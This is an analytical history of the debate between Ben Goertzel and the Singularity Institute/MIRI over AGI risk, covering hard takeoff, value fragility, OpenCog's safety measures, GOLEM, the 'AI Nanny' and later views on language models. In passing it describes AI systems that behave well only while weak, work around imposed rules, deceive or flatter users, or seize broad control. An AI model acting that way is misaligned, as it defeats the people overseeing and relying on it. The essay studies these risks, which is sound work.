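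Goertzel was right that the odds of a random mind being friendly are weak evidence about a mind somebody has designed. But a designed mind may still be unfriendly if its values must match human values closely and its designers get them only roughly right. The first premise, about random minds, therefore matters much less than the second, about how close the match must be.

### How exact do the values have to be?

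Goertzel doubted that human value was particularly fragile. It had already changed a great deal over history and took many forms, and he expected it to keep evolving alongside AGI and other technology.

One LessWrong reader answered that those changes had taken generations, whereas an AGI might remake the world in weeks. He compared human values to a mountain, which withstands the weather but would not survive falling into the sun. Another reader thought Goertzel had misdescribed the problem. In this reader's view, the main difficulty was giving a machine roughly human values in the first place, rather than keeping it from drifting away from them, and most AGI programmers underestimated how hard that was.

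Goertzel used "fragile" to mean that values might break when people's circumstances change, while Yudkowsky meant that a copy of human values with one piece missing might be worthless. Yudkowsky's example, from 2009, was a mind with every human value except the dislike of boredom, which might repeat one ideal experience for ever. History can't settle whether he was right, because the Victorians and the ancient Romans disagreed about a great deal but both disliked boredom. Nor had Yudkowsky shown that every missing piece would do so much damage, or that people could not put it back once they noticed. This was one of the real disagreements between the two sides, and neither had a machine in 2010 on which to test it.

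### How much warning would there be?

On the third premise, Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds. He considered one very unlikely until an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual.

A LessWrong reader replied that the path to nuclear fission had also been gradual, but the reaction itself was not. Someone in Hiroshima who understood the physics would have been no safer. This is a fair warning against assuming that slow research means a slow explosion. But it doesn't quite answer Goertzel's claim that people would see the threshold coming, because the physicists knew roughly what they were approaching and could calculate how much uranium they needed. Goertzel had no such calculation for intelligence. He only expected that a machine as clever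 as a very clever person would be hard to miss.

Goertzel was reasonable not to give odds, but without them he could not treat the danger as small. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put the chance that human-level machines would bootstrap themselves to far greater intelligence anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. He argued that a figure much below 0.1 would require some deep insight into why this was impossible.

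Goertzel answered the last premise similarly. He had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff was to turn out well if it began with an AGI that seemed friendly but wasn't provably so. He expected the odds to depend on features of the machine that researchers would discover by experimenting with early AGIs. He said that nobody knew, and that showing something scary to be possible "is a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely".

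In the comments on the essay, a reader cited a poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where participants put the existential risk from machine intelligence at 5%, and contrasted it with a far gloomier remark Yudkowsky had made about Novamente in 2005. Another reader pointed out that the poll participants were estimating the chance that somebody would create such a machine and that it would then destroy humanity, while Yudkowsky was assuming that Novamente had already succeeded. If the participants had thought there was only a 10% chance of anybody building the machine in time, their 5% would imply a 50% chance that it would destroy humanity once built.

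### Was Bostrom on his side?

Goertzel supported his doubts by saying that most other knowledgeable futurists who knew the Institute's views well also rejected the Scary Idea. He named Robin Hanson, Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Goertzel's claim about Hanson was well supported. Hanson doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, and he was equally sceptical that a provably friendly design would restrain it if it did. The claim about Bostrom was less certain. When a LessWrong reader asked for a source, another offered a paper in which Bostrom urged caution about advanced AI. A third said that Goertzel urged caution too, so the paper didn't answer the question, which was whether Bostrom thought projects like Goertzel's would probably end the human race if nobody had first worked out a theory of Friendliness. Nobody in the discussion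 cited a statement from Bostrom either way.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that existential catastrophe was a plausible default outcome of creating a superintelligence. This claim is weaker than the Scary Idea as Goertzel had defined it, but much closer to the Institute's view than to Goertzel's.

### The case against provable safety

Goertzel doubted that an AGI built without a proof of safety would be deadly, and he also doubted that anybody could produce such a proof. His first reason was that a proof applies to a mathematical computer, while a real computer obeys physical laws that scientists keep revising. He added that no proof could rule out an alien race that was watching humans and waiting to eat them once they reached an IQ of 333.

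These are poor objections. Engineers did not have to rebuild their bridges when Einstein corrected Newton, and a proof that a machine will not attack people is worth having even if aliens might attack them. Goertzel also had two better objections.

One of Goertzel's objections was that "Friendliness" is too vague to prove anything about. Even if a mathematician could show that some design always pursues a goal *G*, nobody knew how to turn the everyday idea of safety into a precise *G*. He argued that people grasp human values mostly through experience and empathy, so the best way to pass them on to an AGI was to live and work with it, and that approach does not easily yield guarantees. He dismissed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a later version of Yudkowsky's Collective Volition, as a great science fiction notion but not a feasible one.

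The other concerned computing power. Goertzel strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. The only route he saw to a proof was his own GOLEM design, which needed far too much computation to be practical. He still thought it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had published.

If both points are right, they are reasons not to rely on proof, but they don't make building AGI any safer. A LessWrong reader noticed that Goertzel presented the fuzziness of human values almost as an objection to Yudkowsky, when Yudkowsky had given it as a reason to be careful. Another argued that anyone who thinks a proof is probably impossible should conclude that nobody ought to work on AGI. This follows only if AGI shouldn't be built without a proof, which Goertzel denied.

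The two sides were sometimes arguing about different things. One reader thought Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be able to prove to itself that a change to its code would preserve its values, and wanted its designers to understand those values properly before they started. On this reading, he had never asked designers to prove to the world that their AI was harmless. The reader compared this approach to fixing a bug in a large program by first working out what design mistake caused it, rather than just patching the line where the trouble shows up. This takes longer but is less likely to create new bugs elsewhere. Goertzel's objections to proof are weaker against Yudkowsky's demand when it is read in this more modest way.

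### Build, study, theorize, decide

In the copy of the essay that IEET posted, Goertzel proposed four steps in place of proof. Researchers would first build some early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video game characters and robot butlers. They would then study these systems' ethical and intellectual behaviour. Third, they would try to develop a solid theory of AGI ethics from the results and from conceptual work. Finally, humanity would decide together what to do next. It might create a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, pause development, or build an "AGI Nanny", much like the Steward of his 2004 essay. He argued that people would make this choice knowing far more than they did in 2010.

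Goertzel said most AI researchers and futurists would find nothing wrong with this plan. He saw that anyone who believed the Scary Idea would find it unacceptable, because one of the toddlers might take off, but he said he just didn't believe the idea.

So the plan assumed part of what it was supposed to find out, and LessWrong readers argued about this in terms of software testing. Some observed that programs nearly always have bugs in the parts nobody has tested. A self-improving AGI would be the worst case, since the first full test might also be the last. Someone suggested that the machine could repair its own faults, but a machine with a fault in its goals has no reason to see it as one. One reader recalled a short story in which the creator of an intelligent ship says that their goal is to reach the stars, then sets a course to land on a planet. The ship takes the course for a mistake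 and corrects it.

Other readers thought it was absurd to make software safer by refusing to run it. One argued that anyone able to build an intelligent machine should also be able to build a test environment that could contain it.

Goertzel had the stronger argument about toddler-level systems. A system that cannot yet hold a conversation is not going to rewrite itself into a superintelligence, and people can learn things by watching it that they would not have learned from theory alone. His third step is harder to defend, because it relies on results from weak systems to support a theory about strong ones. If carefully raised robot butlers still cheated their owners, few people would want to go further. Good results would be much less informative, because a machine might behave well only while it is weak, a silent failure Yudkowsky had described to Goertzel in 2003. Goertzel had conceded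 in 2004 that experiments on simple systems would be of limited value in the end, but the 2010 essay doesn't repeat the concession or explain what had changed.

The theory might also come too late to use. Yudkowsky had told Legg in 2008 that Friendliness was not a module to add to an AGI. If he was right, a team that chose its design for intelligence and learned about ethics afterwards might have to start again. Goertzel could answer that he meant to learn about ethics early, from the AGI toddlers, while he could still change the design, but he would then have to be willing to throw away working code.

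In the last step, Goertzel listed a pause among humanity's options, but near the end of the same essay he wrote that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he did with his career. If people wouldn't stop in 2010, when AGI consisted of a handful of small projects, it is hard to see how they would stop when it nearly worked and was worth a fortune.

Goertzel did see one danger in his plan. "Nasty people" might misuse the early systems, or hurry to create a superhuman AGI that "then does bad things of its own volition". He insisted that this was different from the Scary Idea. One LessWrong reader asked how, and another defended the distinction by comparing it to the difference between worrying that somebody will use a nuclear weapon and worrying that a nuclear reaction will set fire to the atmosphere. The comparison fits people who misuse an early AGI, but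 not those who rush to build a superhuman one, because the Institute feared a machine that does harm of its own accord, and the harm would be much the same whatever its makers' motives.

### An argument nobody had written down

Goertzel's complaint that the Institute had never set out its case divided the readers of LessWrong. One found the complaint odd because Goertzel's reconstruction of the case matched what that reader had long been reading on the site. Another replied that a single link to a clear, well-organized argument would prove Goertzel wrong, and that if no such argument existed, the Institute should make writing one a high priority. Someone suggested Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a global risk, but a reader who looked through its 44 pages found nothing much like the argument Goertzel had asked for. A donor to the Institute asked where the formulas and variables were, and how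 the Institute handled its uncertainty about slow and fast development.

In their March 2012 dialogue, Goertzel and the Institute's Muehlhauser began by listing what they seemed to agree on: AGI was likely within the century, it was a potential existential risk, it could also be the best thing that ever happened to people, and a good outcome would take careful effort. In a new paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value. Goertzel found this almost obvious, but he was annoyed that people from the Institute made a much more extreme claim in conversation, then retreated to this one when he challenged them.

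Goertzel asked the Institute to publicly repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition many of its people shared. Muehlhauser said that the idea was commonly held at the Institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to try to formalize the arguments and then write up the ones for whatever he ended up believing. This was an unusually honest answer from the head of the Institute, whose supporters had been telling Goertzel that it had *proved* OpenCog would kill everyone. In October 2013, Yudkowsky still needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, according to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

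A reader of the dialogue found all this strange because the argument was short. A hard takeoff makes an AI enormously powerful. Its goals become fixed along the way. If those goals leave out anything important to people, the result is horrible. No AI will arrive at human values unless somebody programs them in precisely. Another reader answered that he knew of no impressive technical argument for the last two steps, and that the argument for fixed goals was questionable. Both had a point, since anybody could state the argument in a paragraph, but the Institute had not yet supported each step well enough to justify "almost sure".

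### Intuitions on both sides

Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, disagreed about whether Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" mattered. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel granted that it might be true, but asked who cared about possibility "in principle". He proposed an "interdependency thesis", which holds that different levels of intelligence in the real world tend to go with different goals. Bostrom had written that it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that only wanted to calculate the decimals of pi than one that valued human welfare. Goertzel thought such a machine would very likely lose this goal once somebody connected it to the real world, and adopt a less idiotic one.

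Pi was a poor example because, as a reader pointed out, some people already devote their lives to it, and the work can involve new algorithms, custom supercomputers and much of statistics. Goertzel's general point was sounder, since knowing that something is possible in principle doesn't tell us how likely it is. But the point applies equally to his own thesis. Intelligence and goals might be closely connected in a way that doesn't favour people. Another reader sensibly concluded that nobody knew which goals go with very great ability, so anyone who expected ability itself to lead towards human values had to give a reason.

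Goertzel raised a similar objection to Bostrom's version of Omohundro's drives, which relied on the claim that certain aims are useful for a wide range of goals. He noted that "a wide range" is not "nearly all feasible goals", and that engineers might take care to build machines outside the range. Muehlhauser replied that an intelligent system works out plans instead of following fixed rules, so a superhuman one would try to get around any rule that got in the way of its goal. This is a good reason not to rely on rules added from outside, but it doesn't settle what goal the engineers would manage to give it.

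In his closing remarks, Goertzel said that people at the Institute had strong intuitions but argued for much weaker conclusions. By his account, they were convinced that AGI would kill everyone but argued only that it plausibly might. He admitted that he did the same, writing that "in my case just like yours, reason is far weaker than intuition." He strongly felt that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could fully defend only the claim that both were plausible.

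He then observed that democratic societies demand much less confidence from people who want to try something than from people who want to stop it. A rough intuition is often enough to start even a large project, while a ban takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This description is accurate, and the rule works well for most inventions, because the people who try them bear much of the loss when they fail and others can learn from the failure. But it is a bad rule for a project that might kill people who never agreed to it and leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake.

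### Is "possible but not shown likely" enough?

By 2012, both sides agreed that AGI could end the human race. They disagreed about whether a takeoff would leave people time to react, whether roughly human values would be good enough, and whether people could use experiments on weak systems to predict how strong ones would behave. Goertzel had shown that the Institute had not proved its case on any of these points. He had not shown that the danger was small, and mostly he did not claim to have.

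A LessWrong reader tried to show with numbers why this was not enough. He gave a successful AGI a value of 1, the end of humanity a value of minus a million, and stopping to work on a theory of Friendliness a value of 0. If going ahead carries a 1% chance of disaster, its expected value is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ −9,999

Even if this estimate of the danger has only a 1% chance of being right, and there is no danger otherwise, the expected value is still about −99.

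Somebody objected that this was Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt that he exists. But the wager fails when the probability is so tiny that countless other far-fetched possibilities deserve equal attention, whereas things with a 1% chance, as another reader said, happen quite often. A better objection was that the calculation leaves out the risk of stopping. If careful builders stop and careless ones continue, the chance of disaster might go up. One reader thought the risk was highest at both extremes, since too little rigour leads directly to disaster and too much lets a less rigorous project finish first.

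Goertzel also argued against waiting because advanced AGI could cure diseases, and he joked that anybody who held it back over speculative dangers was killing his grandma. About 150,000 people die every day, or 55 million a year, which was about 0.8% of the world's population in 2010. Even on the very generous assumption that AGI would end all death the day it arrived, a year's delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, counting only people already alive. Someone who had no strong sense of whether a takeoff would go well could hardly be confident that an extra year of safety work would reduce the risk by less than that.

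Goertzel also told Muehlhauser that he would stop his work if somebody gave him a rational argument that it was "most probably" going to destroy humanity. He meant this as a sign of good faith, and most builders offered less. But taken literally, his condition requires a probability above 50%, so he could have continued despite a well-supported 40% chance of killing everyone.

"Possible but not shown likely" was therefore a good answer to the people who accused Goertzel of planning a holocaust, but it did not justify building a machine capable of a hard takeoff. To justify that, he needed a positive reason to think the risk was low, or at least lower than if he left the job to others. He had such a reason for the artificial toddlers, which would be safe because they were weak, as Novamente had been. But each success with them would bring the dangerous machine closer, and OpenCog's code was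 open to anyone, including people who did not intend to stop after the third step and ask humanity what to do.

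## OpenCog's safety plan, 2008 to 2015

Goertzel's four-step plan of 2010 did not explain how to make a powerful AGI safe, a question he had been working on since OpenCog began. In August 2008, he returned to the problem of goal drift in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (Goertzel 2008). He had found new ways to think about the problem, but wrote that he "certainly didn't answer the question". Over the next few years he proposed several safeguards, some for OpenCog and others for machines nobody yet knew how to build.

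Goertzel and Pitt published the longest list of safety measures in February 2012, while both were working on OpenCog. They thought Friendliness could not be guaranteed, so they offered nine ways to improve the odds. They hoped these would make an AGI "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly", but wrote that the size of the improvement seemed impossible to estimate. They therefore could not know whether the nine measures would raise the chance of a good outcome above one half.

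How much the nine measures would help depends on how likely a good outcome is without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each measure independently multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 1.3, so that all nine multiply them by about 10.6. They would then raise a 20% chance of a good outcome to about 73%, but a 0.1% chance to only about 1%. Yudkowsky thought a project without a theory of Friendliness was in something like the second case. The measures are also not really independent, because most of them need slow progress, and a hard takeoff could defeat several at once.

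### Goals and lessons

Goertzel and Pitt wanted OpenCog to have explicit top-level goals. The machine would work out its own subgoals and spend much, but not all, of its activity pursuing them. They thought human motivation was a poor model, because people pursue conflicting goals and often abuse power when nobody can check them. Their design brought Goertzel closer to the goal hierarchy Yudkowsky had asked for in 2002. One of the top goals would be to understand the others better, which resembles Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that treats its goals as hypotheses.

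To make a goal hard to remove, they would embed it in a network of related concepts. If the machine lost its explicit goal of friendliness, its concepts of help and harm might still guide it in much the same direction. But in 2002 Goertzel had seen such a network as a source of drift. The network may protect a goal against a single deletion, but it protects the goal less against a major rewrite that also changes all the surrounding concepts.

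They also wanted moral judgement to draw on six kinds of memory. For example, a game character deciding whether to take another player's food might recall a similar case, register the other player's distress, reason from a rule about sharing and follow a habit learned by imitation. It would also have to notice that the choice was a moral one and consider whether its goal justified the means.

Human teachers would help it learn all this in stages, starting with sharing and leaving abstract justice until later. Players would reward or scold the character, explain their reasons and let it watch how they treated each other. The teachers would have to follow their own principles, or the character's memories of their behaviour would conflict with what they told it.

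OpenCog would start with a bias towards seeking its teacher's approval. But a machine that wanted only approval could behave just as well as Yudkowsky's selfish AI of 2003. Varied lessons might teach OpenCog to care about the other players, but its teacher's praise would not show whether they had.

The design would also slow down self-improvement. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to give the AGI a strong motive to consult people and other AGIs before changing itself. They pointed out that this was almost the opposite of "boxing", which means confining an AI to limit its contact with the world. Consultation could catch mistakes that the AGI would miss on its own, but only while people could still understand the changes it proposed.

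### Other machines and other people

Another measure was to build a community of AGIs with similar ethics, so that if one went wrong the others could correct it. This works much better against individual faults than shared ones. Suppose each of ten AGIs has a 10% chance of acquiring bad values. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least six go bad is about 1 in 6,800. If a flaw in their shared code would corrupt all ten, the chance is 10%. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that a community would not protect people from a single member that went through a hard takeoff and changed its ethics in the process.

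They also wanted to connect AGI closely to the "Global Brain", their term for the network of people, computers and communication systems. A machine could then learn ethics from many people at once, and its makers could use the internet to find out what people valued. But those people would disagree with one another, and somebody would have to turn their views into goals.

Goertzel had proposed a method for this in March 2010, as a simpler alternative to Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (Goertzel, 2010) described a computer search for one set of goals and beliefs that did well on logical consistency, compactness, average closeness to what people actually want and believe, and support from evidence.

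Yudkowsky had used the example of Fred, who decides to kill Steve out of hatred but would be horrified by the decision if he became the person he hopes to be. Yudkowsky's method would go by what that better Fred would want, while Goertzel's would go by what Fred wants now but leave out the murder because few other people want it. Goertzel distrusted any machine that claimed to know people's real wishes, and pointed out that by similar reasoning it might decide Fred did not really want to marry his fiancée.

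Goertzel's method is easier to define than Yudkowsky's, but a widespread prejudice could survive it if the prejudice was simple and contradicted nothing else. Goertzel accepted that his method would probably keep more of humanity's bad side than Yudkowsky's would. He also said that it was not provably Friendly and that different groups would argue for different settings. He thought the main open question was whether the goals it produced, even if they were good, would stay stable as the machine and its surroundings changed.

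By 2012 Goertzel and Pitt preferred the name Coherent Blended Volition to Coherent Aggregated Volition, because people had taken "aggregated" to mean a simple average. They now wanted people to do most of the blending themselves. Groups with opposing views would explore possible futures together in detail, a method that had helped bring a peaceful end to apartheid in South Africa. Everyone would have to agree that the result kept enough of the essence of their own view. This requirement would protect minorities, but among billions of people somebody would almost certainly refuse to agree.

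### Open code and an early start

OpenCog's code was public, and Goertzel and Pitt thought this was probably safer than secrecy, though they did not claim to have shown it. They distrusted self-appointed elites who thought they knew what was best for everyone. They also thought a secret project could lose control of its work if somebody took over its leadership, attacked it or persuaded a member to defect. An open project would let outsiders look for flaws, and Goertzel and Pitt quoted the programmers' saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

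Goertzel and Pitt also took seriously the opposing argument that terrorists could copy the code and develop it in private. They observed that terrorists had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already available, apparently because few of them had the skills to turn it into working technology. They admitted that they could not say how much protection this lack of skills provided. That protection would presumably weaken as AGI software became easier to use.

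Openness also undermines the other measures, because anyone who copied the code could remove the friendly goals, skip the lessons or turn off the motive to consult people. Many reviewers are better at finding bugs with visible effects than silent failures. By 2012 the Singularity Institute preferred closed development.

Goertzel and Pitt did not expect governments to ban AGI. They thought officials would struggle to separate it from useful ordinary AI until an "AGI Sputnik" moment showed everyone that human-level AGI was near. After that, it would look so valuable that some countries would not give it up, and a ban they broke might leave the work to the least careful.

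Their last two measures were to develop the ethics of AGI alongside the software and to start serious AGI work early. They argued that better computers and programming tools would make the same ideas quicker to develop ten years later, so an early start would leave more time for ethical theory to keep up. In 2001, Yudkowsky had also seen cheap computing power as a danger. But an early start helps only if researchers use the extra time to solve the safety problem, and if their work doesn't speed everyone else up by as much. Because OpenCog's code was open, careless projects could use its progress too.

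### GOLEM

Goertzel designed GOLEM, short for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, to deal with goal drift. It would surround another AGI, such as OpenCog, and control how that system changed. Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, gave "an informal but careful argument" that such a machine might keep its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent. It would work as follows:

1. An operating program controls what the machine does, and a repository records the machine's history.
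2. A search program looks for a better operating program.
3. A predictor estimates what would happen if the machine ran each candidate. A fixed tester checks predictors by how well they would have forecast events already in the repository.
4. A fixed goal evaluator scores each predicted future by the original goal.
5. A fixed "metaprogram" installs the candidate with the best expected score, and the search continues.

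So it chooses the program p with the largest value of

Σ_w P(w | p) · G(w)

where w is a possible future, P(w | p) is its predicted probability if the machine runs p, and G(w) is how well it satisfies the original goal. Suppose the present program scores 0.60. One candidate scores 0.72, and another scores 0.40 but would give itself 0.95 by a new goal of its own. GOLEM installs the first, because the second candidate's opinion of itself doesn't count.

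In the drift Goertzel described in 2002, each version of an AI judged the next. GOLEM instead judges every version against the same goal, G, which the search cannot rewrite. It can still misjudge how well a program will serve that goal. If 1,000 candidates are equally good and the predictor's errors follow a bell curve, the one that looks best will typically be overrated by about three standard deviations. The tester can't fully correct this, because a history of weak programs may be a poor guide to how a far more powerful one will behave. Somebody must also write G, which is as hard for GOLEM as it was for Hibbard's agents.

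GOLEM was impractical mainly because of the computation it needed. There are about 10^30 possible programs only 100 bits long, and a useful AGI would be far longer. A clever search could skip nearly all of them, but building that search, and a predictor good enough to guide it, would itself take very powerful AI. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) still described it as hard to show that such a machine would improve at a useful rate. It also put a possibly harder job first, making AIs below human level behave ethically in an "ethically dubious human world".

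Goertzel (2020) argued that an extremely powerful mind that had already improved itself many times might keep roughly the same goals. But he thought more practical AGIs, with human-like goals, would probably come first, and he knew of no reason to expect that they could modify themselves without their goals drifting radically.

### The AI Nanny

In September 2011 Goertzel returned to the guardian AI he had disliked in 2004. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed a machine that would hold back superintelligence while people worked out how to create it safely. It would control a worldwide surveillance system and a huge number of robots, help end disease, scarcity and involuntary death, and prevent any technology that threatened its work. It would strongly resist changing its goals or rapidly becoming more intelligent, and would hand over power to a more intelligent AI within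 200 years.

He argued that nobody could stop technology from advancing, that small groups would be able to do more and more damage, and that people would be less and less able to watch them all. He still thought such a guardian would be much easier to build than a self-improving AI that was likely to stay Friendly. As an admirer of freedom, he found the idea odious, but he compared it to government, which he also considered odious but necessary.

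The main objection was that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, which the Nanny was supposed to buy time to solve. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, credits this argument to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Goertzel had already answered a stronger version, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving Friendly AI. He called this "wholly implausible" because a Nanny would not have to keep its goals through radical self-modification, and its makers would not have to predict something massively more intelligent than themselves.

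He was right about the first difference, but it removes only part of the problem. The Nanny would still need the right goals from the start. For instance, it was supposed to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, so it would have to predict the reactions of billions of people. It could still do something that 40% of them found monstrous.

The machine was also less limited than its name suggests. Goertzel imagined that it might be as far above people as people are above apes. Apes have not been able to correct our mistakes, and people might be equally unable to correct the machine's. He agreed that nobody could specify its goals precisely, so he added a goal of staying open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood them, but he conceded that it might misunderstand that goal too. He answered only "Oops" when he considered what would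 happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the machine took over.

Goertzel thought people should get a feel for the Nanny before giving it much power, and should compare it with the alternatives rather than with perfect safety. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that the Nanny would be the safer choice. Goertzel and Pitt raised another difficulty in 2012, when they suggested that one team might use a copy of OpenCog to build a Nanny while another used the same code to rush towards superintelligence.

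### The reply to Bostrom

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the Institute's concerns to a much larger audience in 2014. In a long review, also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) found nearly all the book's core ideas in Yudkowsky's earlier work. He repeated his 2010 complaint that people often presented a possible catastrophe as a likely one. He also argued that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had mistaken the dangers of one type of machine, the reward maximizer, for the dangers of AI in general.

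Goertzel preferred the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who see a mind as something that organizes itself and outgrows its earlier forms as it interacts with a changing world. If AGIs turn out like that, arguments about a machine that pursues one foolish goal forever are less relevant, though such an AGI might outgrow kind goals too. But some of Goertzel's own designs were close to the fixed-goal machines he was criticizing. GOLEM picks whichever program best serves a fixed goal, and the Nanny was to choose the actions it calculated would best achieve its preset goals.

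Goertzel also agreed with Bostrom on points that made his own plan harder to carry out. He expected human-level AGI in one to two decades. Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity 16 years later, in 2045. Goertzel thought the gap would be significantly shorter, which would leave people less time to study human-level machines before much stronger ones arrived. He accepted that breakthroughs could come suddenly, and that superhuman AGIs might differ from people far more than Einstein differed from a village idiot.

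### What OpenCog carried out

OpenCog's actual work was much more modest. In 2010 Goertzel, Hugo de Garis and nine others published a paper on using it to control virtual characters and humanoid robots. In 2012 the team was working on game AI, robotics and conversation. Goertzel and Pitt described how far the software had got, and by their account most of the nine measures were still plans:

| Measure | Position in 2012 |
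|---|---|
| Several kinds of ethical knowledge | The design had matching kinds of memory, but their use in ethics was mostly a proposal |
| Teaching ethics in stages | The team intended to have players teach game characters |
| A stable hierarchy of goals | Virtual characters had explicit needs, but the team had not chosen them to promote friendliness |
| Slow self-improvement with human involvement | Nobody had yet experimented with a machine capable of this kind of self-improvement |
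| Links to the Global Brain | A proposal |
| Building consensus among people | A proposal that needed new internet tools |
| A community of AGIs | OpenCog ran mostly as a single application, and a tool for translating thoughts between copies did not exist |
| Ethical theory alongside software | Under way, mainly as papers |
| An early start on AGI | Under way |

The characters' needs included energy, company and "certainty", which encouraged them to explore. The team mainly wanted to understand how these needs interacted and affected behaviour. This was reasonable early research that might have helped in designing a safer goal system later. But the characters sought company because their programmers had given them a need for it, not because they had learned to care about anyone.

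In 2011 Goertzel thought an AI Nanny was possible in a couple of decades if people made a serious effort. At the end of 2015 he wrote that technology was still "pretty far from human-level AGI", and this was true of OpenCog too. GOLEM remained a design, and *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which covers the project's successor, still presented GOLEM as a very simplified sketch.

OpenCog was too weak to harm humanity, with or without the nine measures, so its record up to 2015 is almost no evidence of whether the plan would have worked. The team could have learned more from, for example, a character that had been taught to share and then became clever enough to steal without its teacher finding out. If it had kept sharing, that would have been some evidence that the lessons had given it more than a wish for approval.

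## What the builders have said since deep learning and language models

While OpenCog's team was working on game characters and robots, other companies got much further by training very large neural networks to predict text, an approach few people in Goertzel's circle had chosen. OpenAI released one of these language models as ChatGPT in November 2022, and politicians and chief executives were soon discussing AGI, a subject Goertzel could once raise only in the bar after a conference. The builders of the 2000s could now compare their expectations with machines that millions of people used, and Goertzel and Voss mostly decided that these were the wrong kind of machine.

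### The wrong kind of machine

In January 2023 Goertzel wrote on his blog that ChatGPT was "perhaps just a teensy bit" of progress towards human-level AGI. In October 2024 he called OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, a big step, but not exactly towards AGI. But on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, he guessed that language models with minor additions could take over something like 95% of human jobs, because most work repeats what somebody has already done and recorded on the internet. He thought they lacked creativity, and that a model trained on all the music written before 1900 would never invent jazz. If asked to combine West African rhythm with European classical music, he thought, it would set a Bach fugue to an African beat.

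Mathematics is a clearer test of creativity than music, because a proof of an open conjecture can't already be in the training data. AI systems have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades, so Goertzel would at least need a narrower definition of creativity. His other main complaint was that a model stops learning once a company has trained it and put it on sale, whereas a brain keeps changing as it thinks. He would make a language model one part of an AGI, a store of knowledge that the other parts consult.

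Voss was harsher. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), he and Jovanović thought it "extremely unlikely" that minor enhancements would turn language models into AGI, because the models were unreliable, reasoned poorly and could not keep learning. In a 2026 Boom Room interview, *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, he agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that language models were an off-ramp on the road to AGI. He said that a child learns to talk and reason from a few million words while a language model needs trillions, and that a brain runs on 20 watts.

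This comparison shows that language models don't learn as people do, but not how capable or dangerous they can become. A jet burns far more energy than a goose and still flies faster. The theory also lets both men treat a language model that flatters or deceives its users as evidence against language models, not against their own projects. Voss and Jovanović added that early AGI systems would do very badly on existing benchmarks. That may be true, but it leaves outsiders with no easy way to tell an early AGI from a program that doesn't work.

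### A fast takeoff around 2029

Goertzel gave the fullest account of his present views in a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He still thought Kurzweil's date of 2029 was about right for human-level AGI, though it might come in 2027 or as late as 2032. Shapira reminded him that in 2007 he had talked of reaching it in ten years. Goertzel answered that the title of his talk had ended "If We Really, Really Try", and that hardly anybody with money had tried until ChatGPT.

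He expected the machine's abilities to increase massively within six to twelve months of that milestone. He thought it would take that long only because the machine might be cautious about altering itself, as a person would be about putting a soldering iron into their own head. He thought it could use its hardware ten or a hundred times more efficiently just by rewriting its software. In 2010 he had declined to give odds on a hard takeoff, but now he expected something close to it.

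When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel said that nobody had a rational way to estimate it. Pressed for a number, he picked "π percent" because pi is a nice number. He was more serious about the risks of not having AGI, and thought that putting them below 0.01% was optimistic about geopolitics, given nuclear weapons, advanced bioweapons and the people in charge of them.

Shapira then asked Goertzel whether he would rather make every AI project in the world twice as fast or twice as slow. Goertzel chose faster, because he believed his own group would reach AGI first either way. He gave little reason to expect this, and admitted he did not aim to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic. Doubling everyone's speed would also halve the time his group had to study its own machines.

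He thought the most dangerous period would be the one between human-level AGI and superintelligence, when rival governments might race to upgrade their machines. His 2010 plan ended with humanity deciding together whether to go on. In 2026 he said a rational, democratic world government that could speed up or slow down AGI was a pleasant idea for science fiction. Without a collective decision, the plan has no way to slow or stop development.

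### Orthogonality and parenting

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Goertzel replied the next month, repeating his old complaint about treating a possible catastrophe as a near certainty and adding an argument from biology. He wrote that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and also tend to be emotionally warmer, and that people extend compassion more widely than most other mammals do. He took this as a sign that intelligence and values are closely linked.

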